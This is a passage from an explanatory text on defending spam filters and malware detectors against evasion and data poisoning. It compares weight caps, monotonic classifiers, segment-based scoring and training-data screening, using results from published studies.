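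Sec-SVM also changed which modifications helped the attacker most. These were mostly additions against the ordinary detector, such as a request for a touchscreen or for permission to use stored credentials, both rare in malware, but mostly removals against Sec-SVM, such as hiding a call to a common system function. The tuning procedure had chosen a tighter limit for negative weights than for positive ones, so adding benign-looking features achieved less. Removing a function call is harder than adding a permission, since a mistake can stop the app from running. The experiment changed only the recorded features, so it doesn't show how many of the modified apps would still have worked.

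The limits themselves needed tuning. Demontis and colleagues tried nine combinations, with upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and the same three sizes for the lower limits. For each combination, they trained the detector five times, on different parts of the training data, and simulated attacks on the part left out. They then chose the combination with the highest value of

$$A+0.01\,S$$

where *A* is the detection rate without an attack and *S* the average detection rate under attack. Since *S* lies between 0 and 1, even a perfect result under attack could make up for a loss of at most one percentage point in ordinary detection. This kept the cost in accuracy low, but it may also have ruled out limits that would have given more protection. Another designer would have to choose this trade-off again and decide which attacks to simulate.

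An attacker who makes enough changes can defeat any limits on feature weights. In one simulation, the attacker knew neither the weights nor the learning method and made malware resemble harmless apps. This worked less well at first than attacks that used such knowledge, but after many changes the malware and harmless apps had almost the same features. No choice of weights could then separate them, and the designer would need features that are harder to imitate.

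### Why compact models are easier to evade

Engineers often want a sparse model, in which most weights are zero. It uses less memory, runs faster, and is easier to explain because only a few features affect the score. These advantages matter for a detector that runs on a phone, such as Drebin. But a sparse model has to put large weights on the few features it uses, and an attacker needs to change only those features.

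A standard way to get a sparse model is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights. If ten features carry the same information, this penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for ten weights of 0.1, so it does not encourage the model to use all ten. A penalty on the largest weight alone favours the ten small weights, but it results in a larger model. Sec-SVM gave weights of nearly the same size to almost all of its 10,000 features, while an ordinary Drebin detector usually gives non-zero weights to only a small fraction.

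The better penalty depends on how the attacker changes the input. Changing every pixel of an image by a tiny amount *ε* can shift the score by *ε* times the sum of all absolute weights, so keeping that sum small limits the damage. Adding *k* words to an email can shift the score by *k* times the largest weight, so the largest weight has to be small. Sparsity could therefore serve as a defence in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), which dealt with tiny changes spread across images of handwritten digits, but that result doesn't carry over to added words.

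*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compares five ways of penalising a classifier's weights when detecting spam and malicious PDF files. The spam filter used 200 words as features, and the PDF detector used counts of 114 keywords. Each was trained on 250 legitimate and 250 malicious examples, and the experiment was repeated five times. Penalising the largest weight gave the detector whose performance declined most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

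They also proposed a compromise that combines the two penalties:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_j|w_j|+\rho\max_j|w_j|$$

Increasing *ρ*, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes the model more secure but leaves fewer weights at zero. In the tests, this combination produced much sparser models that were still reasonably secure.

On the PDF files, the compromise was more secure than an ordinary support vector machine even though its weights were less even overall. The measure of evenness covered all weights, but the positive ones were of no use to an attacker who could only add keywords. Security against benign-looking features depends on the size of the negative weights, so a designer who checks only whether the weights are even overall can misjudge the risk.

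These comparisons all count features and don't measure the attacker's effort. Raising the minimum from three words to fifteen barely hinders a spammer who can paste in a sentence or an office signature containing all fifteen. The same increase helps the defender much more when the attacker is modifying a program and each added feature could break it.

### What a cap does against poisoning

Both Demontis papers tested only evasion. A cap limits how far poisoning can move a single word's weight, since a weight kept between −*B* and +*B* can change by at most 2*B*. But a dictionary attack shifts the weights of thousands of words at once, and an ordinary message may contain dozens of them.

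In naive Bayes, the word that occurred in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones has a weight of −2.30, which rises to +0.73 after 101 poisoned messages. The table shows what happens to a legitimate message with ten such words if its score starts at zero and the filter flags any score above zero.

| Filter | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes without a cap | −23.0 | +7.3, flagged |
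| Naive Bayes with weights cut to at most 0.2 | −2.0 | +2.0, flagged |

The cap reduces the shift from 30.3 to 4, but it also reduces the message's original distance from the threshold, and the filter flags the message with or without the cap. A filter that learns all its weights jointly under a cap could behave differently, so this calculation can't predict how poisoned data would affect Sec-SVM.

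A cap is more useful against a marker made of a single feature. No number of poisoned examples can push that feature's weight below −*B*, so the detector still catches malware whose margin *m* is larger than *B*. To get around this, the attacker needs a marker with at least *m*/*B* features. The marker that Severi and colleagues used against a linear Android detector had 30 features, which could subtract up to 6 from the score even with a cap of 0.2. Poisoned files might also influence the cap if the designer chooses it by testing on the same data, as in the Android experiment.

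### Capping the total

With a cap on single weights, *k* added features can still shift the score by up to *kB*, and nothing in the cap limits *k*. The designer could limit the number of features that count, but then innocent words may crowd out suspicious ones, as they can in SpamBayes. Another option is to limit the total that all negative weights together can subtract. If *P* is the sum of the positive weights in a message, *N* the total size of its negative weights and *T* the limit, the score becomes

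$$P-\min(N,T)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, *T* is 3, and no negative weight is below −0.2. Because of the cap on single weights, a spam message with *P* = 2.5 needs at least thirteen innocent words to get through. A message with *P* = 4 never gets through, because the cap on the total keeps its score from falling below 1, which it reaches after fifteen innocent words of weight −0.2.

Capping the total that innocent words can subtract makes the filter more likely to flag legitimate mail that contains many mildly suspicious words. A long newsletter might have eighteen words with a weight of +0.2 each, which add up to 3.6. If the cap is 3, the filter flags the newsletter even if its other 2,000 words are typical of legitimate mail. The problem grows with length, because longer messages tend to contain more suspicious words while the cap stays the same.

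Dividing the score by the number of words would help long newsletters, but would also let the spammer dilute his message with neutral text. An advertisement with three spam words of weight +2 averages 2 per word, and adding nine neutral words lowers the average to 0.5. Raising *T* would help the newsletter too, but would let more padded spam through. Lowering *T* does the opposite, and at *T* = 0 innocent words can't lower the score at all, which has the same effect as forbidding negative weights.

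## Letting features count only as evidence of harm

A monotonic classifier's harm score never falls when an input gains a feature or a feature's value rises. The simplest way to build one is with a sign constraint, which forbids negative weights. Decision trees and neural networks can also be monotonic.

### Why adding features cannot rescue a flagged input

Let *x* be the feature values of an input and *x*′ those of a changed version, and write *x* ≤ *x*′ if no feature is lower in *x*′ than in *x*. A classifier with score *f* is monotonic if

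$$x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x')$$

Suppose the classifier flags every input that scores at least *τ*, and it flags *x*. If the attacker only adds features, then *x* ≤ *x*′, so

$$f(x')\ge f(x)\ge\tau$$

and the classifier flags *x*′ as well.

This guarantee holds for any number of added features, related or not, even if the attacker knows every detail of the classifier. But it covers only inputs that the classifier already flagged, and only changes that don't lower any feature's value.

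### How designers enforce monotonicity

In logistic regression, the designer only has to keep every weight at zero or above. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) does this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. The constant that the filter adds to every score must then be negative, or the filter would flag even an empty message. In training, legitimate mail still determines how far below zero this constant has to be and which words are too common in ordinary mail to get a positive weight.

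Deleting the negative weights from a finished filter would be cruder than training it under the constraint. Suppose an ordinary filter gives "invoice" a weight of +1.5 and "attached" a weight of −2, and the two words usually occur together in legitimate mail. Deleting the −2 raises their combined score from −0.5 to +1.5 in every genuine invoice that contains both. A filter trained under the constraint can lower the weight of "invoice" to compensate.

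Decision trees have no fixed weights, so they need a different rule. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree is a series of tests, such as whether a program imports a certain library, and ends in a number. XGBoost can require that the branch for a higher feature value never ends in a lower number than the other branch. If programs without the library average 0.2 and programs with it average 0.6, XGBoost might set a boundary at 0.4. All later results must then stay below 0.4 in the branch without the library and above 0.4 in the branch with it. A sum of such trees is also monotonic.

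A neural network computes weighted sums in several layers and applies a simple function to each sum, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any sum in the first layer, so it cannot lower any sum in later layers or the final score.

### The cost to legitimate mail

The invented advertisement from the earlier examples has three spam words with a weight of +2 each, so it scores +6. A long club newsletter with sixty ordinary words that are slightly more common in spam, each with a weight of +0.1, also scores +6. In a filter with negative weights, the members' names and other typical words would bring the newsletter's score well below zero. If no word can lower the score, the filter flags both messages or neither, wherever the threshold is.

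Training can reduce this problem by setting many of the small weights to zero, but the filter then loses the evidence those words provided. Spam that contains only mildly suspicious words will get through more often.

Some errors are unavoidable in any monotonic filter that scores the words of a message. If someone forwards a spam message to the IT department and adds a question, the new message has all the words of the spam and a few more. A filter that flags the spam must therefore flag the forwarded copy, however much training data it has. Similarly, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that if a malicious program differs from harmless ones only in lacking signs of harmlessness, a monotonic malware detector can't flag it without flagging them too.

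Evidence of harmlessness can still count if the attacker can't fake it. Incer and colleagues used digital signatures, which show who published a program, as such evidence. Their feature is 1 if the program *lacks* the signature of a particular trusted company and 0 if it has it. A malware author can easily remove a signature, but this only raises the score. They accepted only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then checked the list by hand, so an attacker gains nothing by creating a new signature.

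### Detecting Windows malware with fewer features

Incer and colleagues checked in which direction an attacker could easily change each type of feature in an existing malware detector. They kept 8 of the 13 categories, including imported functions, file operations, and changes to the Windows registry, where programs store their settings. An attacker can easily add any of these, but removing one may stop the malware from working. They dropped network addresses, for example, because an attacker can simply move to another server.

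They also had to redefine some of the features they kept. Malware authors often use packers, tools that hide a program's contents. The original detector had a separate feature for each packer, so switching packers would have turned one feature off and another on. The new detector records only whether the program uses any packer. It also replaces exact counts with features such as "opened at least 32 files", which stay true if the program opens more files.

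The data covered 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues labelled a program malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. They chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic one caught 61.9% at 1.0%.

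This is a drop of about 13 percentage points, not 13% as the paper's summary says. The ordinary detector missed 25.4% of malware and the monotonic one missed 38.1%, which means the monotonic detector caught 17% less. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 points across test dates. Part of it may come from the missing features rather than from monotonicity, since the ordinary detector used all 200,000 features and the monotonic one used about half. Incer and colleagues did not report how an ordinary detector would do with the reduced set.

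They also didn't simulate any attacks. Their claim that the detector is secure depends on the proof and on their judgment of which features an attacker can easily lower.

### Spam filters and neural networks without negative weights

Fleshman and colleagues tested the sign constraint on two public collections of email, with the 10,000 most common words as features. Their simulated spammer knew every weight and added the words with the most negative weights.

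| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Added words that got all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 7 |
| 2006 | No negative weights | 82.6% | 82.0% | No number is enough |
| 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007 | No negative weights | 93.6% | 94.0% | No number is enough |

The constraint also led the filter to flag legitimate mail as spam. If the test messages had the same share of spam as the full collections, the constrained filter flagged about 15% of legitimate mail in the 2006 test and about 7% in the 2007 test. These rates are too high for any mail service. Raising the threshold would reduce them but let more spam through.

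Fleshman and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2 million Windows files to detect malware from particular six-byte sequences. They compared an ordinary version with one constrained to count sequences only as evidence of harm. Adding 41 harmless sequences got every malicious file past the ordinary version, but adding any number of them could not help a file evade the constrained version. The constraint reduced the share of malware the detector caught from 98.7% to 88.5%, while the share of flagged files that were malicious hardly changed.

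The other detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The attacker appended an unused section filled with harmless-looking bytes. This got 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files past the ordinary version and 0.6% past the constrained one. The proof seems to rule out even 0.6%, and these files got through because of how MalConv handles short files. It fills the unused space after them with a special padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat this symbol as weak evidence of harm. The appended section replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence.

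*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites other studies that successfully attacked the constrained MalConv by appending bytes, and attributes the weakness to the network's embedding layer. This layer uses a table to convert each byte into eight numbers. Replacing one byte with another can lower some of these numbers, even if the table and all later layers contain no negative values. A network without negative weights is monotonic in the numbers it receives, so its output can still fall if adding content to the file lowers them.

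Neural networks that receive a simple list of features avoid this problem. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applied the constraint to an Android malware detector that uses Drebin's features. An attacker who could add any entries to an app's manifest got 96.7% of the malware past the ordinary network and none past the constrained one. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of malware, but the constraint raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%.

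Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to regain some accuracy. The best of these networks did worse on every measure, including accuracy without an attack. He suspected that a small negative weight in one layer could grow large when later layers multiplied it, but penalties designed to prevent this didn't help much.

These results also qualify the earlier finding that compact models are easier to evade. A constrained filter may use few features because it gives typical innocent words a weight of zero, but an attacker still can't evade it just by adding words. Relying on few features does help an attacker who can remove or disguise words.

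The same principle works for detectors that monitor a program while it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the log of a program's activity can raise the program's score but never lower it. Malware therefore can't reverse a detection by adding harmless activity, so the detector can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

### Combining a monotonic model with an ordinary one

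A monotonic detector misses more malware than an ordinary one, so Incer and colleagues tried running the two together and flagging a program if either detector flagged it. The false positives from both detectors add up, so each needs a stricter threshold. The table shows their results for one test date in November 2013. The last column gives the share of malware that the system is sure to catch if the attacker makes only the changes that Incer and colleagues consider easy.

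| System | False positives | Malware caught without an attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 73.7% | None |
| Monotonic | 1.1% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Flag if either does | 1.1% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

The combination caught almost as much ordinary malware as the unconstrained detector. The attacker can evade the unconstrained detector but not the monotonic one, so the guarantee still covers everything the monotonic detector flags at its stricter threshold. The combination seems much better than the monotonic detector alone, unless nearly all malware authors pad their files.

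Microsoft has used monotonic logistic regression in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018, alongside unconstrained models. According to a 2019 company blog post, the monotonic models detect less malware overall but catch some files that the others miss because of added harmless features. Microsoft had three monotonic models in use by then. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them was the only model to block malware. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no false positive rates.

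Whether Defender keeps the guarantee depends on how it combines the models. Microsoft describes "stacked classifier ensembles", in which another model makes the decision based on the scores of all the others. Suppose this model averages two scores and flags anything above 3. It flags a malicious file that scores 4 on both. If the attacker adds harmless features that lower the ordinary score to −4, the monotonic score stays at 4, but the average falls to 0 and the file gets through. To keep the guarantee, the system would have to flag every file whose monotonic score is high enough, regardless of its other scores. The figure of 200,000 devices suggests that the monotonic score can sometimes determine the result by itself, but the blog post doesn't give the rule for combining scores.

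Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary model by default and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack. The guarantee would then hold only if the attacker could not avoid triggering the switch.

### Finding features that an attacker can only raise

The security of a monotonic classifier depends on its features. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust if an attacker cannot turn its verdict from "malicious" to "harmless" by changing a program without breaking it. A monotonic classifier is robust if such changes can never lower any of its features. They also prove that, conversely, every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier with different features.

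A simple proof of this uses the robust detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". The attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature can only rise, and the rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is monotonic. (The published proof uses the detector's score instead of its verdict. It assumes that the attacker's changes never lower the score, which is more than the paper's definition of robustness requires.) The result is of limited practical use because a designer would need a robust detector to construct the feature. But a designer who wants robustness can still restrict the search to monotonic classifiers, as long as the choice of features remains open.

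The ERDALT method tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the count of CreateFile calls by 1 and raises the count of CreateFileEx calls by 1, so neither count is safe to use by itself. Their sum stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can use it.

ERDALT places a layer *L*, which computes weighted sums of the original features, in front of a monotonic neural network. Let δ be the change that one step of an attack makes to the features. Training pushes the layer towards satisfying

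$$L\delta\ge 0$$

for every δ in the examples. If a program has features *v* and the attacker makes the changes δ<sub>1</sub> to δ<sub>n</sub>, the monotonic network receives

$$L\Big(v+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)=Lv+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\delta_i\ \ge\ Lv$$

The score can't fall, because none of its inputs has fallen. But this is guaranteed only if the examples include every δ that an attacker can produce and training satisfies the condition exactly. A new kind of change may have a δ that isn't in the examples. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as robust only "empirically".

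They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs, with 1,033 attack examples for the methods that needed them. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files the detector had caught, allowing each attack one minute. The table's AUC again measures how reliably a detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones, and the last column is the share of files for which all eight attacks failed. EMBER is the large feature set that Severi and colleagues also used.

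| Detector | Features | AUC without an attack | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary random forest | EMBER, without those that attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

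On the EMBER features, the monotonic network resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary one. The attacks could lower the values of many of these features, so the constraint reduced accuracy without providing its usual protection. With forty features whose values are hard to lower, the monotonic network resisted every attack, but its AUC of 69% is too low for practical use.

ERDALT was more accurate and more robust than the ordinary neural network, but its AUC was 4.5 points lower than that of the boosted trees, the best unprotected detector. A simpler method beat ERDALT on both accuracy and robustness. Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature whose value fell in any of the attack examples and trained a random forest, another combination of decision trees, on the rest. This forest isn't monotonic, so it isn't guaranteed to resist other attacks, but ERDALT offers no guarantee against unfamiliar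 changes either. Training ordinary tree-based detectors on the attack examples, without removing features, stopped about 95% of attacks and kept the AUC at 97.6%.

### Judging a message by its worst part

A filter can also limit the effect of innocent words by scoring parts of a message separately. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divide each message into segments and treat it as spam if at least one segment is spam. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that segment *j* is spam, the probability for the whole message is

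$$1-\prod_{j}(1-p_j)$$

In the nine-word example, the advertisement scored +6 and the signature −6.24, so naive Bayes let the message through with a total of −0.24. If the filter scores them as separate segments, the advertisement has a 0.998 probability of being spam and the signature has a 0.002 probability. The formula gives 0.998 for the whole message, so the filter flags it.

The difficulty is separating the advertisement from the padding. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways to do this on 36,674 emails from the 2006 collection, training on older mail and testing on newer mail. They padded half of the spam with up to 500 innocent words and set the threshold so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

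| Filter | Spam caught without padding | Spam caught with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into suspicious, neutral and innocent | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam was padded, so these figures understate the effect on padded messages. If logistic regression still caught 98.6% of the unpadded spam, it caught only about 15% of the padded spam.

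Cutting messages in half fails if the spammer adds enough words to dominate both halves or scatters the added words through the advertisement. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 words, the filter caught only 50.6% of spam. Sorting the words by type avoids this, because a word's position no longer matters.

Sorting doesn't make the filter monotonic, though, because added words can reduce the probability of spam that the innocent and neutral segments contribute. The message's score can't fall below that of the suspicious segment, which padding can't affect. When Jorgensen and colleagues used only the suspicious segment, padding had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of spam. When they used all the segments and added every innocent word the filter knew to every spam message, it caught 74.3%. The similar figures suggest that this attack removed nearly everything the other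 segments had contributed.

Judging a message by its worst part also makes false positives more likely in long messages. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate paragraphs, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 39% of legitimate messages with fifty paragraphs.

Herzog and colleagues combine this idea with a monotonic classifier in MalSets, an Android malware detector. MalSets treats each feature of an app as a separate segment. A language model converts the feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small neural network then adjusts. For each position in the list, MalSets keeps only the highest number across the app's features. Adding a feature can raise this maximum but never lower it. MalSets then adds up the maxima with non-negative weights, so the whole detector is monotonic.

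Taking the maximum also helps with the sixty ordinary words. If each has a value of 0.1 in the same position, their maximum is 0.1, whereas their sum is 6. Mild evidence can still add up across positions, but a long list of similar features no longer counts as much as one strong sign of harm.

Reading the names of features also lets a detector score features that first appear after training. Most monotonic detectors have a fixed list of features, so new ones add nothing to the score. In Herzog and colleagues' data, which covered 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not occurred in the training year. They report that MalSets matched the best existing detectors when there was no attack, and that five kinds of attack, each adding as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, never got malware past it. If other researchers confirm this, monotonicity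 may reduce performance by much less than the 13 points Incer and colleagues found, at least for Android apps.

### When the attacker can lower a feature

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise harmful features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes an extreme example in which an attack that could change a file's features without restriction defeated monotonic classifiers every time, by deleting the code that made the file harmful. When the researchers required the changed files to remain malicious, the classifiers caught all of them.

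Spammers can hide suspicious features more easily than malware authors can. A program usually stops working if its author deletes a function it needs, but readers still understand an advertisement that spells "mortgage" as "m0rtgage". The misspelling replaces a suspicious word with one that is unfamiliar to the filter. Letting words count only as evidence of spam therefore protects a spam filter less than a similar constraint protects a malware detector, and it also causes the filter to block more legitimate mail. Malware authors can also disguise harmful features by packing their programs, which is why Incer and colleagues count the use of a packer as suspicious.

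An attacker can lower the values of some features just by adding content. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of the share of each byte value in a program's readable text. Adding text made of other bytes reduces that share. The same applies to any average or percentage, including a spam score divided by message length. Replacing shares with counts solves this, because padding can't lower a count.

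Sequences are vulnerable too, because an attacker can break them up by adding content. A spammer can evade a filter that looks for the phrase "buy now" by inserting a word in the middle. Incer and colleagues dropped sequences of Windows function calls partly for this reason, since malware can make extra calls that do nothing.

A similar problem arises when a filter limits how much of a message it uses, as SpamBayes does with its limit of 150 words, because added words can displace suspicious ones. Non-negative weights guarantee only that increasing a feature's value won't lower the harm score, so a designer also has to check how the filter turns the raw input into features.

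### What poisoned data can still do

The proof does not cover how the classifier got its weights, and Incer and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has not influenced the training data. In the closest test, Herzog and colleagues included correctly labelled, padded malware in each detector's monthly retraining. MalSets had the best combined score for catching malware and avoiding false alarms. But the attacker had designed this malware to evade the detectors, not to corrupt their training.

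Monotonicity stops attacks that use an added marker to make malware look harmless. A poisoned monotonic detector is still monotonic, so it gives malware with the marker at least as high a score as the same malware without it. The attacker can at best make the detector ignore the marker, however many harmless files containing it he submits. This protection doesn't cover markers that require lowering a feature's value.

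The attacker can instead reduce the weight of features that indicate harm. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a weight of +2.30 in naive Bayes. If 46 more messages containing the word enter the training data labelled legitimate, it becomes as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and its weight falls to zero. A sign constraint stops the weight from falling further, but spam that was caught only because of this word now gets through. A malware author could do the same by adding correctly labelled harmless programs that use a packer or open many files to the training data.

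Monotonic detectors may be more vulnerable to this. A monotonic classifier that passes one input must also pass every input that has only some of its features, by the same inequality as in the proof. An attacker can therefore write a harmless program with all the suspicious features of his planned malware, plus some innocent ones. An ordinary detector could learn to pass this program by giving the innocent features negative weights, which makes them a marker of safety without changing the weights of the suspicious features. A monotonic detector can learn to pass it only by treating the suspicious features as less harmful, and it must then pass the malware too. Training usually tolerates some errors, so the attacker would need enough of these programs to outweigh the real malware with the same features. None of the experiments with monotonic detectors described here measured how many programs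 that would take.

Dictionary attacks still work, because they raise the weights of ordinary words. Polygraph, a worm detector, counted only evidence of harm, and Newsome and colleagues showed how an attacker could make it block legitimate traffic. Forbidding negative weights can make the damage worse, because words that the attack missed can no longer lower a message's score. The table shows this for a legitimate message with fourteen words that each occur in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. The attacker sends 101 spam messages containing ten of those words. The ordinary filter flags scores above 0, and the constrained filter, which sets negative weights to zero, flags scores above 3.

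| | Ordinary naive Bayes | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | −32.2, passed | 0, passed |
| After the attack | −2.0, passed | +7.3, flagged |

A monotonic filter also makes it easier for an attacker to block one particular message. If the filter learns to flag a short spam message that contains only a rival company's name and the word "bid", it must flag all messages that contain both, whatever else they contain.

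## Screening training data and limiting each example's influence

A filter's owner can try to remove poisoned examples before training, or train in a way that prevents a few examples from changing the result. Limiting the filter's weights, by contrast, does not stop an attacker from poisoning its training data, and forbidding negative weights can make a dictionary attack more damaging.

### Testing each message before training on it

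Along with their attacks on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues proposed a screening test called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures how much harm a message does by training on it and counting the errors. For each candidate message, the owner

1. draws 20 messages at random from mail he already has and trains a filter on them,
2. trains another filter on the same 20 messages plus the candidate,
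3. runs both filters on 50 other messages whose labels he knows, and counts how many more errors the candidate caused,
4. repeats this with five random draws and rejects the candidate if it causes many more errors on average.

One message can noticeably change word scores in the 20-message training set. Suppose 10 of the messages are spam, and a colleague's name occurs in one of the legitimate ones. With the SpamBayes formula and the starting values used earlier, the name scores 0.25, which indicates legitimate mail. Adding one dictionary attack message that contains the name raises its score to 0.48, where SpamBayes ignores it. Any of the attack message's words that are new to the filter rise from 0.5 to 0.75. In a filter trained on 10,000 messages, one more message would hardly change the score of a word the filter has seen dozens of times.

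Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values therefore catches every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. But the test was small and preliminary, and they did not check whether RONI would reject legitimate mail.

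Barreno and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 100 messages for training and 100 for counting errors. They set the cutoff using 50 ordinary messages, rejecting any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again caught every dictionary attack message. When attack messages with the Usenet word list made up 1% of the training data, SpamBayes recognised 47% of legitimate mail as legitimate without RONI and 95% with it.

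This time RONI also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without an attack, these rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suspect that some ordinary messages confuse the filter more than they help it.

RONI is much less effective against focused attacks, because the owner counts errors on old mail that may have little in common with the target. RONI caught 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when he guessed all of them. The table shows how often SpamBayes still labelled the target as legitimate when attack messages made up 1% of about 1,000 training messages.

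| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Poisoned examples that train a detector to treat a marker as a sign that a file is benign should escape RONI for the same reason. If none of the owner's existing files contain the marker, training on marked examples causes no errors on those files.

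RONI also evaluates each message separately, so it could miss messages that do harm only in large numbers, as when an attacker splits a dictionary attack into thousands of 900-word messages. Neither test included this attack, but RONI would still reject the very long messages that made 1% poisoning so effective.

### Adjusting the thresholds to the poisoned scores

Nelson and colleagues also tried a dynamic threshold, which leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and changes the scores at which SpamBayes labels a message legitimate or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise spam scores too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail after the attack, new thresholds could separate them again.

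The owner trains the filter on half of his mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, he counts the spam messages that score below it, *N*<sub>S,<</sub>(*t*), and the legitimate messages that score above it, *N*<sub>H,></sub>(*t*), and computes

$$g(t)=\frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t)+N_{H,>}(t)}$$

This value rises from 0 to 1 as *t* increases. The filter labels messages legitimate below the point where *g* is 0.05 and spam above the point where *g* is 0.95, and labels everything in between "unsure". (Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90.)

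With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, however many attack messages it was trained on, and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the training data. This is partly because the formula sets the upper threshold at the point where 19 spam messages score below it for every legitimate message above it. If the attack has given 50 legitimate messages very high scores, the threshold has to rise until either those scores fall below it or 950 spam messages do.

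The user then has to search through nearly all of the spam to find the legitimate messages, which is most of the work the filter was supposed to save. Dynamic thresholds also do little against a focused attack, which raises one message's score relative to all the others.

### Removing unusual examples

Discarding training examples that look unusual takes less computation than testing what each example does to the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five versions of this method in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The simplest treats each message as a point with one coordinate per word, finds the average point of each class, and discards the messages furthest from the average of their class. Another measures this distance only along the line between the two averages. The other three discard messages that are far from their five nearest neighbours,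 that a model trained on all the data fits badly, or that depart from the main patterns in the data. Each version removed 5% of the examples in each class.

Outlier removal should easily catch a dictionary attack message. If each coordinate is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, a message with 90,000 different words is 300 units from an empty message, while one with 400 is 20 units away. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing poisoning attacks they tried could get past the defences, but those attacks were not designed to evade outlier removal.

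Researchers have designed poisoning attacks to evade defences that screen training data. One test used 4,137 training messages from a collection of Enron email and a support vector machine that misclassified 3% of new messages. Adding 3% poisoned data, or about 124 messages, raised the error rate to 24%, whichever of the five defences the owner used. On film reviews, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative, 3% poisoning raised the error rate from 12% to 29%.

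These defences can be misled because they judge each example by comparing it with the rest of the data, some of which comes from the attacker. A strange message stands out on its own, but a group of similar ones can look like an ordinary type of mail. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the attacker can add small random differences to the messages. Defences based on the average of a whole class are harder to mislead in this way, since a few examples barely move the average. But they have to allow examples to differ from the average by some distance, and the attacker can choose the most harmful examples within that distance.

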